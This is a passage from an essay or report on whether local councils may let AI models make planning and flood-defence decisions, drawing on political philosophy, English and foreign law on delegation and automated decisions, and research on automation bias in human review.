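Under this argument, models can still do many tasks, such as reading an old map or forecasting a river level, because these don't decide what people owe each other. The argument also explains why a Mill Lane resident may accept a council decision she thinks is wrong. Her vote counted as much as anyone's, but she has no similar reason to defer to a neighbour just because his analysis is better.

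The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a rival account, in which an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act better on the reasons that already apply to them. People would then have some reason to obey an accurate model, as they have to heed a good flood warning. But Raz made an exception for matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. His account also works best where there is a right answer that people would recognise. If residents of Mill Lane and Quay Street disagree about whether jobs matter more than elderly people's homes, they will also disagree about whether following the model helps them act better on their reasons.

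The legal philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government by algorithm. He worries that it leaves people unable to take part in public decisions or understand them. Councillors could have the same problem even if they formally made the final decision. Few residents can follow a human engineer's hydraulic calculations either, so some lack of understanding is normal. The worry is serious when nobody the residents trust can follow the reasoning and challenge it on their behalf.

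The council could easily make one premise false by voting to authorise the model. Whether that would be enough depends on what else people need from those who decide for them.

### Accountability

In 1972 Weizenbaum foresaw a situation in which "no human is any longer responsible" for a machine's output, and people therefore have no basis for challenging it. The argument from accountability starts from the premise that anyone who exercises public power should answer for it to the people affected and risk losing office over it. A model can't do this because it has no office, reputation or freedom to lose. It can produce an explanation, and a council can switch it off faster than the council could dismiss an officer, but switching it off penalises nobody.

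A council could preserve some accountability by naming a person to answer for everything the model does, as British ministers already answer to Parliament for thousands of decisions they never saw. But if the residents of Mill Lane ask the responsible councillor why they must leave, and she can say only that the model has an excellent record, she is answering just for the choice of model. They can vote her out for that. To answer for the choice of street, she would have to understand the reasons well enough to defend them, and she would need to have been free to refuse. A councillor who meets both conditions has made the choice herself, with the model as her adviser. The evidence on human review bears on whether busy people do this in practice.

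Even if accountability is only a way of getting good decisions, an accurate model does not make it unnecessary, because the people affected cannot check that the model is accurate. When a council decides which streets to save, for example, residents have only the supplier's word and a 50-year forecast, which most of them will not live to check. Accountability can make decisions worse, since a councillor facing an election may save the street with more voters. But residents still need to be able to question and remove the person who decides, because they have no other way to test what they are told.

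### Reciprocity

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that a judge should be someone who could be in the position of the person judged. Its main example is the criminal jury, whose verdict is a form of self-rule because each juror knows that she could one day be the defendant. Unlike a councillor, who can at least imagine losing a home, a model can't be evicted or fined, so its judgement is not self-rule, however good it is. John Tasioulas, a philosopher of law, also counts reciprocity between judge and judged among the values that automated judgement threatens.

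Planning fits this argument badly. English rules deliberately exclude the people with most at stake. They normally stop councillors from voting on a matter in which they have a financial interest, so a councillor who owned a house on Mill Lane would have to leave the room. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that it is enough to be exposed to decisions of that kind, and that every councillor depends on some protection that a later council might withdraw. That is plausible for councillors but less so for a planning inspector from another county.

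*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies more generally that reversing roles is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. If sharing the risk makes human judges careful, a model that is careful anyway loses nothing by not sharing it. This reply succeeds unless reciprocity matters for its own sake. It might, since tenants with a kind and competent landlord may live well without governing themselves. But these tenants lack a say in the rules, so the objection is again about authority.

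*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that role-reversibility makes mercy possible and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Mercy has a place in planning enforcement. For example, a council may let a family stay in an unlawful caravan until their daughter has taken her exams. If software granted the delay whenever a child had exams, the family would have a right to it, and it would no longer be mercy. Many families would prefer the right, because mercy can depend on whether the officer likes them. Role-reversibility is therefore a fair reason to want a person involved in punishing or evicting someone, but it adds little when a council is choosing between routes for a road.

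### Value judgements and reasons

The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that people should not give machines evaluative decisions, meaning those that end in a value judgement such as "fair" or "acceptable". One way to support his claim is this:

1. Nobody should hand a task to a machine without some way to check how well it performs.
2. A value judgement has no independent result to check it against.
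3. People should therefore not hand value judgements to machines.

Engineers can check a flood forecast against the river's level, but a judgement such as "Mill Lane has the weaker claim" can only be checked against what other people think. The assumption that the model reasons better than officials also rested on planners preferring its reasons, which shows that the model persuades planners, not that its reasons are better. If a supplier advertised a model as 95% accurate about fairness, the figure would mean that the model agreed with the people who labelled the test cases in 95% of them.

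Nobody can check a councillor's value judgements for accuracy either, so if the argument ruled out models, it would also rule out councils. Its defenders could say that councillors need no accuracy score because their right to judge comes from being elected, but then they are relying on authority again. The argument shows only that a council can't justify delegating a value judgement by citing the model's accuracy, because accuracy has no clear meaning for such judgements.

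Another argument is that people are owed reasons. Solove and Matsumi (2024), who argue against automating decisions about people, say that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable information, which changes the nature of the decision. This describes scoring tools well, but a language model can take account of a letter that contains no numbers. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that machines are generally harder to understand than people. People's reasons can also be hard to identify, since an officer who refuses an extension may sincerely give one reason when she acted on another.

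Reasons also commit the people who give them. If the council says it is giving up Mill Lane because Quay Street has more jobs, residents can cite that reason when another street with few jobs floods and the council wants to save it. A model can draft the reason, but it binds nobody until someone with authority adopts it. Councillors can therefore leave the drafting to a model, but they must read the reasons and be willing to apply them again.

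### Changing aims

In the 1960s London's planners intended to build a set of motorways called the Ringways through the city. A good optimiser given their objective of moving traffic would have found better routes. But residents came to care more about the homes in the way, and the plan collapsed in 1973 when Labour won control of the Greater London Council on a promise to stop it.

A community must be able to change its aims, and it often discovers that it wants to change them when it faces a hard decision. If a model makes those decisions, the community will have fewer chances to notice that its aims no longer suit it.

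Huq agrees that someone has to specify a machine-learning tool's goals fully, whereas human decision-makers can work with partly open goals, which lets the law adapt. But he argues that a political system can provide for correction elsewhere, without having a person make each decision. For instance, the flood town could review its policy every five years.

That would be enough if the reviewers learned what they needed to know. Suppose the model decides 500 applications for flood grants and councillors receive a table showing 460 approved and 40 refused. The table would give them no reason to rethink their policy. If the model also sent them ten unusual cases and ten chosen at random, they would see how the policy was affecting people. So the argument supports regularly showing councillors real cases, but the model could still decide most of the 500.

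The case for leaving the choice with people is harder to make if the model can forecast how residents' values will change. It might predict that by 2040 the town will value keeping neighbours together more than it values jobs, and therefore recommend saving Mill Lane. Councillors should want to know this, because it might persuade them. But if the model acted on the forecast, it would impose an aim that residents do not yet hold and have never debated. Its decisions could also make the forecast come true, since workers who lost their jobs on Quay Street might leave the town and no longer vote there.

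### The case for the model

All these arguments compare the model with a council that deliberates properly, but real officials fall short of that standard. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, collects evidence of how much professionals disagree about identical cases. At one insurance company, executives guessed that two underwriters pricing the same risk would differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%.

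The book divides error into bias, the average error, and noise, the spread of judgements around their own average:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a site has room for 100 homes and five officers estimate 80, 95, 110, 125 and 140. Their average is 110, so their bias is 10, which adds 100 to the mean squared error when squared. The variation among their estimates, or noise, adds another 450, for a total of 550. A model that always answered 110 would have the same bias but no noise, so its mean squared error would be 100, less than a fifth of the officers'.

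Consistency matters even when there is no right answer, because approval for a home extension shouldn't depend on which officer handles the application. But differences between areas may reflect what their voters want, for example if Dorset protects views and Camden prefers homes. A single tool used by all 317 English planning authorities could remove those differences along with the inconsistency between officers, and a bias in the tool would skew decisions in every area the same way.

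Defenders of automation also point out that public bodies already rely on instruments and experts to make decisions. For example, flood sirens can be triggered by a river gauge, which is preferable to having a minister estimate the water level. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, two American scholars of regulation, argued in 2017 that agencies could use machine learning responsibly within the principles that already govern their other tools. The comparison with a gauge is convincing for predictions, though a person still chose the level at which the sirens sound. For judgements, the better comparison is with unelected experts such as planning inspectors. They settle disputes about what neighbours owe each other, so a supporter of the authority argument has to explain why an inspector may do this and a model may not. The best explanation is that inspectors work under a minister's authority and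 are personally accountable for their decisions.

Huq considers four grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and effects on society at large. He finds none of them sufficient. In his view, people already take part in machine decisions when they design the tool and choose its data, so the dispute is about when they should be involved. He proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce. At a minimum, a "well-calibrated" tool does not rely on flawed training data and meets the usual standards of performance. On this view, a flawed tool is a reason to demand a better one. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* adds that people should prefer human errors only if machine errors are harder to correct.

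In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, a Psyche article for general readers, Huq warns that individual appeals can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and 200 people appeal, including 30 of the 50. If the officials hearing the appeals are right 80% of the time, they will correct 24 mistakes but reverse 34 sound decisions, and the number of wrong decisions will rise to 60. If they are right 95% of the time, it will fall to about 30. Huq would rather use appeals to find out whether the model has a systematic fault. A planning authority could hear each appeal and also check whether the successful ones have something in common.

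His case is persuasive for the decisions he clearly limits it to, which are those that officials make in large numbers, that depend on a prediction, and for which there are enough past records. He leaves out ethical questions and the political questions of "aggregation, distribution, and belonging", and Mill Lane plainly raises one of these. He excluded them because machine learning could not answer them, which was reasonable in 2020. But a language model will now give a careful answer about which street has the stronger claim, so anyone who still wants to exclude such questions needs a reason that doesn't depend on what machines can do.

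### Whether a council can authorise a model

Suppose the council resolves that for four years the model will decide which flood defences to maintain, and that a majority of councillors can end the arrangement at any meeting. The premise that nobody has authorised the model is then false, because the residents authorised the councillors, who authorised the model just as they authorise planning officers.

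How much a council decides before it delegates a choice to a model matters more than whether it delegates at all. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a legislature holds its power on loan from the people and so may not pass it to anyone else, but modern governments delegate every day and could hardly function otherwise. If the council has fixed how many jobs it would give up to save a home, the model only has to work out the consequences. But if the council tells the model to do whatever is fairest, it leaves the model to decide what the town will put first.

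The power to revoke the model's authority protects residents well when decisions are small and frequent. If the model makes 300 repair decisions a year and councillors dislike the first 20, they can stop the other 280. But this power gives Mill Lane almost no protection, because its residents face the decision only once, and by the time councillors see what the model has done, builders may have removed the wall and families may have sold up.

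The council also has to remain able to take the choice back from the model. If it dismisses its flood engineers because the model has replaced them, it may find five years later that nobody can take over. Keeping a few engineers would cost money that the model was supposed to save. It would also help if the model's authority ended after four years unless councillors voted to renew it, because the choice would then return to people if they did nothing.

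If the council also let the model decide whether to renew its own authority, residents would have no one they could instruct to end the arrangement, even though the model might judge the question better than councillors. According to the authority argument, power over people must come from them, and it makes little sense to say that it still does when they can't take it back. People must therefore decide whether a model has authority, on what terms, and for how long, however accurate models become.

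Authorisation therefore does defeat the argument in many routine cases, where the choice that must stay with people is the councillors' choice of terms. It does not defeat the argument when the model would make a one-off decision about who loses a home. Councillors would have to authorise the model before they knew whose home it was, and accountability would then require one of them to defend reasons that none of them had considered. The residents of both streets could remove most of this difficulty by agreeing unanimously to accept the model's answer, as two firms may agree to accept an arbitrator's, but a majority of the town could not agree on their behalf.

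### What the public accepts

Polls on AI decisions give mixed results. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked people in 11 countries, including China and the United States, about giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. 51% of the Europeans were in favour, but in Britain 69% were against. In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of American adults thought it unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions, even though the scores would only inform the decision. Both polls predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what people think now. In a British survey published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

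*AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, by Lat, mentions a "human-AI fairness gap", the finding that people see human judges as fairer than AI ones. In experiments with Americans, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that the gap had more to do with how accurate and thorough people expected the decision to be than with human warmth. It narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave reasons that were easier to interpret. If doubts about accuracy explain much of the gap, it may shrink as models prove accurate. It would then be poor evidence for keeping a choice with people even when the model is accurate.

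A council can use opinion research to find out whether residents will trust a decision enough to comply with it, and whether they feel that a model treats them as objects. The research can't show that a decision is legitimate. Even if 80% of the town were happy for the model to choose between the streets, the 60 people on Mill Lane would still be entitled to ask someone to explain the choice. Public opposition wouldn't make the model's flood forecasts less accurate either.

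Public opposition to an effective model can be expensive. After lead contaminated the water in Flint, Michigan, the city used a machine-learning model to predict which homes had dangerous pipes. Huq calls the tool highly effective and reports that the city dropped it in 2018 under pressure from the community. Alexis Madrigal reported in *The Atlantic* that crews found pipes that needed replacing at about 70% of the homes they dug up in 2017, but at only 15% in 2018. Finding 1,000 such homes takes about 1,400 digs at the 2017 rate and 6,700 at the 2018 rate. Some of the decline was probably unavoidable, because crews had already replaced many of the most obvious pipes.

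The residents had reason to want certainty, because a family whose neighbours had lead pipes could not tell from a low probability that its own water was safe. The model's estimates of where lead was likely could not settle whether every household was owed a definite answer. The city could have promised to check every home and used the model only to decide which to dig up first. Families at high risk would then have got help sooner, and nobody would have had to rely on a prediction indefinitely.

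## What the law lets public bodies hand over

Even if the flood town's councillors had good reasons to authorise a model, they could delegate their planning powers only in ways Parliament allows. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), a list of projects from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, treats it as an open question whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. Judges developed the relevant rules to hold human officials to account, and councils must work out from them what they may do with software.

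### Who may receive a council's powers

Section 101 of the *Local Government Act 1972* lets a council arrange for a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another local authority to carry out its functions. A committee may then pass a function to a sub-committee or an officer, and a sub-committee may pass it to an officer. The section gives officers no similar power. This fits the rule against sub-delegation, an old presumption in English law that someone given a power may not pass it on unless the statute allows it.

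Software is not on the list, and neither are individual councillors. *Responsibility and Functions*, part of the constitution of Maldon District Council in Essex, notes that the 1972 Act gives no power to delegate to them. A later Act lets cabinet members decide some matters alone, but not planning applications. It would be surprising if a council could hand a planning application to a program when it may not hand one to a single elected councillor.

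Parliament has mentioned computers explicitly when it wanted them to make decisions. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it, and the Finance Act 2020 lets the tax authority use computers for work that tax law had given to its officers. Section 101 has no similar provision for computers.

A council could reply that section 101 also covers anything "conducive or incidental to" carrying out a function, and that software is only the officer's means of deciding. This argument works well for a tool that reads maps or drafts reports, but is much weaker for a system that issues refusals overnight without an officer deciding anything. The safest reading is that a council may use software to help an officer decide, but needs a new statute before it lets software decide alone.

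A council that delegates a function under section 101 can still exercise that function itself, so it can take a choice back. Under the Act, only the council itself, not a committee or an officer, may levy a rate, which was the main local tax in 1972.

### The National Scheme of Delegation

Since 31 October 2026, the UK Government's *Town and Country Planning (Discharge of Local Planning Authority Functions) (England) Regulations* (2026) have largely determined which planning applications officers decide. Officers already decided 96% of English applications before the law changed, according to *The National Scheme of Delegation*, a guide by the law firm Foot Anstey.

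Officers must now decide all householder applications, minor commercial applications and schemes of one to nine homes on less than half a hectare. They must also decide whether to approve the details of most schemes that already have outline permission, unless the scheme has at least 500 homes or 50,000 square metres of floorspace. Larger developments, listed buildings, advertisements and work on protected trees go to an officer too, unless two people agree to send the case to a committee. According to the ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, those two people will usually be the head of planning and the committee's chair. They may refer a case only if they think it raises a significant planning matter or an issue of economic, social or environmental significance to the area. Since both must agree, either can keep a case away from the committee.

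Under draft guidance from the UK Government, councils would no longer be able to let a single councillor call in an application, or automatically send one to committee once it attracts a certain number of objections. A private developer's scheme could draw 3,000 letters of objection and still be decided by an officer.

The scheme prevents councillors from deciding the case of the woman who needs a 4.5-metre extension, so the officer is the only person at the council who can accept her reason for departing from the rule. PlanAssist handles householder applications like hers, so the last accountable person before an appeal is an officer who starts from its draft.

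The scheme also creates a new task: someone has to choose which eligible applications the head of planning and the chair will consider referring to committee. *Planning committee reform*, the UK Government's response to a consultation, says councils will not have to consider every one. If a model made this selection and marked a contested application as routine, the application would go to an officer by default, and councillors would not be involved unless someone overruled the model. The regulations contain no rule about how a council should make the selection.

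Where the scheme sends an application to an officer, the regulations do forbid the council from making arrangements that limit her discretion over how to determine it. This appears to rule out telling her to follow a tool's recommendation unless a manager agrees otherwise. But the regulations define "arrangements" as those made under section 101, and a council might argue that a staff manual or a software setting is not one of them. Ministers must review the regulations by 31 October 2028 and could settle the point then.

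### Policies and other people's scores

An officer with the legal power to decide can still break the law by applying a policy too rigidly, which lawyers call fettering her discretion. The usual test comes from *Stringer*, a 1970 case about building near the Jodrell Bank radio telescope. A minister may follow a policy provided it "does not preclude him from fairly judging all the issues" in each case (quoted in the Estates Gazette). A council may therefore tell officers to refuse extensions of more than three metres, but it may not tell them to ignore an applicant's reasons for needing more. If a tool applied the limit and left the applicant's letter explaining those reasons out of its summary, the officer could break this rule without knowing it.

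*Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, from the same year, concerned an application to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister's policy was to refuse such applications unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that belonged to the housing minister.

In a later case, Ealing Council challenged a rule of the Audit Commission, which rated councils. The rule capped a council's overall rating if another inspectorate gave its social services no stars. Ealing argued that the commission had handed its judgement to the inspectorate. In 2005 the Court of Appeal upheld the rule because the inspectorate had the right skills and the commission had decided for itself how much the stars should count. By analogy, the flood town could lawfully use a supplier's risk scores if it decided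 for itself what each score should trigger. If it accepted the supplier's default threshold without considering it, its position would be closer to the housing minister's in *Lavender*.

### *Smith* and the apprentice's report

The leading case on signing someone else's recommendation concerned a very large illuminated banner that Stephen Smith wanted to hang on a building in Shoreditch, east London. Hackney Council refused consent because of how the banner would look, and Smith appealed. The Planning Inspectorate was short of inspectors and had recruited graduates to help them, so it gave the case to an inspector and an apprentice planner. By law, only the inspector could decide the appeal.

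The High Court judge, Kerr (2022), in *Smith v. SSLUHC*, set out what they did:

1. They discussed the case, and the apprentice spent about half an hour at the site.
2. They talked several more times, at first about missing documents.
3. She wrote a report recommending that he dismiss the appeal. In it she judged that the banner would be "obtrusive" and that removing graffiti from the wall would not outweigh the harm.
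4. He read the documents, looked at the photographs and decided that he did not need to visit.
5. He added one sentence, which said that he had considered the evidence and her report and was dismissing the appeal on that basis. He gave no further reasons.

Kerr quashed the decision because the process was unfair. He accepted that the inspector had made the decision, so he did not rest his ruling on unlawful delegation. But a junior officer had formed the first view on the only issue in the case, which gave the inspector "a powerful steer", and the inspector's freedom to disagree did not make the process fair. Kerr thought such officers should report facts, evidence and arguments and leave the planning judgement to the inspector.

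The Court of Appeal reversed this in May 2023. Landmark Chambers' *Court of Appeal judgment given in appeal on PINS’ use of Appeal* (2023), from the chambers of the government's barristers, quotes the central point: "The decision remains that of the inspector." Estates Gazette's *Secretary of State for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities v Smith* reports that the court held the apprentice had not decided anything, even provisionally. She could recommend an outcome and give reasons, and the inspector was free to reject them. The court found no evidence that she was seriously underqualified, and said that judges should not set the qualifications for such posts. It also held that the inspector did not have to show Smith the apprentice's report before deciding, because the apprentice was part of the Inspectorate's internal process and not a witness.

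Smith did not contest the appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal overturns judgment on use of appeal planning officers* (2023), so the three judges heard no argument defending Kerr's reasoning. Their ruling still binds the High Court.

### What *Smith* implies for a draft written by AI

Neither judgment concerned AI, so applying them to AI drafts requires inference. The most natural inference is that an officer may adopt a draft word for word if she has made the decision herself. The Court of Appeal considered what the inspector had done, not who had written the text. If an apprentice's recommendation is not a decision, a model's probably isn't either.

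But the inspector told the High Court that he had seen every document and considered every issue in the report. Smith had also complained that the apprentice lacked some documents when she visited the site, and Kerr rejected this because the inspector had read them all before deciding. An officer who reads only an AI draft could not say this in her defence. If the draft left out the letter about bats, she would have decided without it, and courts have long quashed permissions for omissions of that kind, whoever did the drafting. Officers who read the file can therefore rely on *Smith*, but a council that counts on saving time because they no longer read it should not expect the same protection.

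Other parts of the ruling may not carry over to AI. A model from an outside company is harder to describe as internal machinery, especially if the company has chosen what the model looks for, so a court might want applicants to see the draft and comment on it. The court also noted that the apprentice had a relevant degree and training. A future judge could ask a council to show that it had tested its model, or could decide that this is not for the court to review either, since the officer can reject a bad draft.

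Kerr's reasoning would be more favourable to a very good model than one might expect. The government had relied on an earlier case, *Varma*, in which the Duke of Kent had to decide whether a student could stay on his course and followed the advice of a judge. Kerr distinguished it partly because the judge was better qualified than the Duke, whereas the apprentice was less qualified than the inspector. A model that outperforms planning officers would be more like the judge than the apprentice.

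His proposed division of work would also suit an AI tool, which could set out the facts, policies and objections but leave the section on planning merits for the officer to write. After the Court of Appeal's ruling, the law does not require this, but a council could still choose it. The choice should depend on how strongly a finished draft influences the person who signs it, which needs to be measured by experiment rather than inferred from case law.

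### Four ways of drawing the line

Other legal systems have rules written specifically for automated decisions, or older rules that could apply to them. These systems use four different tests: whether the authority has discretion, how the decision affects a person, how serious its impact is, and what kind of function it involves.

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Many building permits could qualify, because German law entitles an applicant to a permit if the project breaks no rule. An exemption from a rule is normally discretionary, so software could not refuse one alone. The test has a weakness, because it does not reserve every question of judgement for a person. Deciding whether a new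 house "fits in" with its surroundings takes a good deal of judgement, but German courts normally re-examine that question in full, so the authority legally has no margin of judgement and section 35a would not require a person to decide.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that authorise such decisions with safeguards. An organisation might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each result.

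The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It looked at what had determined the outcome rather than who had the final say, which was the Court of Appeal's question in *Smith*. On that approach, a recommendation that officers almost always adopt could count as the decision. The ruling does not bind English courts, but they may take it into account.

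Britain has since loosened its restrictions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement", provided they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so a decision on an application that describes a woman's stroke would be harder to automate lawfully than one on a neighbour's application that contains no such data. The new rules don't give councils any further power to delegate, so an automated refusal could comply with data law and still fall outside what section 101 allows. They also protect only individuals, so a company applying to build a warehouse could not rely on them.

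Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems, including tools that only assist an official, into four levels by impact, from brief and reversible effects to permanent ones. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The main difficulty is that departments determine the level with a points-based questionnaire. A system that scores 55% belongs at level III. If its department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the department may deduct 15% from the score, which moves the system to level II, where software may decide alone.

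An older doctrine in the United States limits delegation according to the nature of the function. A federal law of 1998 describes an "inherently governmental function" as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that government employees must perform it. Such functions include exercising discretion in applying the government's authority and making value judgements in its decisions, but not gathering information or giving advice. Congress had contractors in mind, and nobody has settled how the doctrine applies to software that a contractor supplies. The doctrine binds only the federal government, while cities and counties make most American planning decisions.

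Suppose the flood town had to obey each rule, and that each applied to software:

| Rule | Giving up Mill Lane | Setting the flood threshold at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: discretion | A person must decide, if this counts as a decision in an individual case | Not covered, because it is a general rule |
| EU and UK: effect on a person | Probably not covered, unless the choice relies on data about particular residents | Not covered, because it is not a decision about a person |
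| Canada: impact | A person must decide | Not reserved, though senior officials must approve the higher-impact systems that use it |
| United States: function | A person must decide | A person must decide, because it sets policy and involves a value judgement |

The American test best fits the argument that people should choose what a model aims for. It is also the hardest to apply, because officials can disagree about which choices involve a value judgement but usually agree on whether a rule gives them discretion.

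### Statutes that let software decide

The best-known Australian and New Zealand statutes on automated decisions concern visas, benefits and border control, not planning. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions under specified parts of migration law. It treats those decisions as the minister's own and lets the minister replace one with a decision more favourable to the applicant. New Zealand's Immigration Act also lets officials approve automated systems.

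An Australian tax case shows why such clauses matter. In 2014 a taxpayer called Pintarich received a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in full settlement of his debt. The tax office later said that he still owed interest. In 2018 two of three federal judges agreed, holding that there had been no decision to waive the interest because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The third judge thought the law's idea of a decision should change with technology. On the majority's view, a homeowner who received permission from an automated planning system might have no permission at all unless a statute treated the system's output as a decision.

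New Zealand has no overarching law on how its government should use automated decisions, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). The commission's president, Mark Hickford, warned of both poor practice and "unnecessary risk aversion", since officials who do not know what is lawful may avoid useful tools. The commission expected to start its review in mid-2026.

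California has gone further with a 2022 law that requires most of its cities and counties to use an online system that checks applications for home solar panels against the building code and can issue permits immediately. The law excludes systems larger than 38.4 kilowatts and exempts the smallest cities and counties. California already required local officials to approve small solar installations that met health and safety requirements, so the software took over a task that left them little discretion. A project that might harm public safety can still go to an official.

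England often avoids individual planning decisions without using software. National rules allow many small extensions without a planning application, provided they stay within fixed limits on size and position. Ministers settled these cases in advance when they chose the limits, which Parliament could have rejected. The soundest legal way to automate routine planning decisions is probably to remove the discretion openly first, then let a machine check the measurements.

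### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee their use effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, reject the system's output and stop it from running. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that matter most to public planners.

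The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include deciding planning applications. It does include safety components in the operation of roads and water supplies, systems that assign pupils to schools, and systems that assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, including housing assistance. A tool that places a child in a school would therefore need human oversight, but one that recommends which school to close probably would not. Closing a school may affect far more children, but the list concentrates on systems that assess individuals.

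Some listed systems are exempt from the duty because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. In England the Act matters only indirectly, for example because suppliers may build one product for both markets.

### Weights and thresholds fixed before any case

English law gives people several ways to challenge a planning decision but few ways to challenge the numbers behind it. Courts will intervene if an officer ignores a relevant consideration. But in 1995, in a dispute over a Tesco supermarket, the House of Lords confirmed that the planning authority decides how much weight to give each relevant consideration, as long as the result is not irrational. A court is therefore unlikely to correct a weight that came from a software default if the officer adopted the result.

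Equality law requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex and disability, and they may not delegate this duty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached it by using facial recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. A council that buys a risk model therefore needs to check for itself whether the model makes more errors for some of these groups. Living in a particular district is not a protected characteristic, so if homeowners in Riverside get more false alarms than those in Hilltop, the duty helps them only if the difference is linked to one that is, such as race.

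The Law Commission considers judicial review, the usual way to challenge a public body in court, poorly suited to examining automated decisions. The flood threshold shows one reason. Lowering it from 20% to 5% would bar building on another 250 plots, but each owner would learn only that she had been refused because her own plot was too risky. She normally has six months to appeal to an inspector, who can reconsider her plot but cannot change the threshold for everyone else. Few court cases have tested such systems. *Public law litigation in the automated state*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, reports that the charity's register had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in government decision-making as of 2025 and warns that a lack of judicial scrutiny could let unlawful practices develop.

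How much scrutiny the number gets depends on where a council records it. If the flood town puts its 5% threshold in the local plan, residents can object to it, an independent inspector has to examine the plan, and councillors have to vote to adopt it. None of this is required if a supplier puts the same figure in a settings file. Because a local plan takes years to revise, the town could use it to set limits for the threshold and require councillors to vote in public before any change is made.

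## Whether human review keeps the decision with people

In *Smith*, the Court of Appeal relied partly on the inspector's freedom to reject his apprentice's report. Researchers can test whether people use such freedom in practice. The answer matters because the safeguard public bodies most often offer is human review, in which a person checks a model's output before it takes effect. MHCLG Digital's promise that officers will still do the weighing in PlanAssist cases depends on such checks.

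### How a model can settle a decision that a person signs

People who start from a suggested answer tend to finish close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. For example, a planning officer may open an application for a side extension and find a draft that recommends refusal because the neighbour's kitchen would lose too much light. If she had started from the drawings, she would have asked how much light the kitchen would lose and whether that mattered. With the draft in front of her, she is more likely to ask whether anything is wrong with it.

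Accepting an AI's draft is also less work than rejecting it. A reviewer can accept it with one click, but to reject it she has to write new reasons and perhaps explain herself to a manager. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

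Some systems make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. The Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend immigration cases for action. Privacy International, a campaign group, reports that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either. Both accounts can be true, and an official with a long queue would still have a reason to accept recommendations to save time.

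Time savings can lead to larger caseloads. If PlanAssist saved the full 58% that Larter and Thacker report, an officer who used to spend five hours on each case could handle 19 a week instead of eight, and her manager might come to expect that many. She could then no longer spend five hours on a doubtful case without delaying others. Research on aviation, medicine and the military, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their mental workload is high.

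Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with an AI model, though the evidence is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. When they performed colonoscopies without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of them in the three months before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used AI and found no significant loss of skill. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. But the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Neither study provides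 much evidence about an officer who joins a council after it adopts a drafting tool and never learns to write an assessment herself.

These pressures encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence should have raised doubt. They also encourage rubber-stamping, which means approving an output without forming one's own judgement. An officer can read every page and still show automation bias, so giving her more time may prevent rubber-stamping but not the bias.

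### When review adds errors

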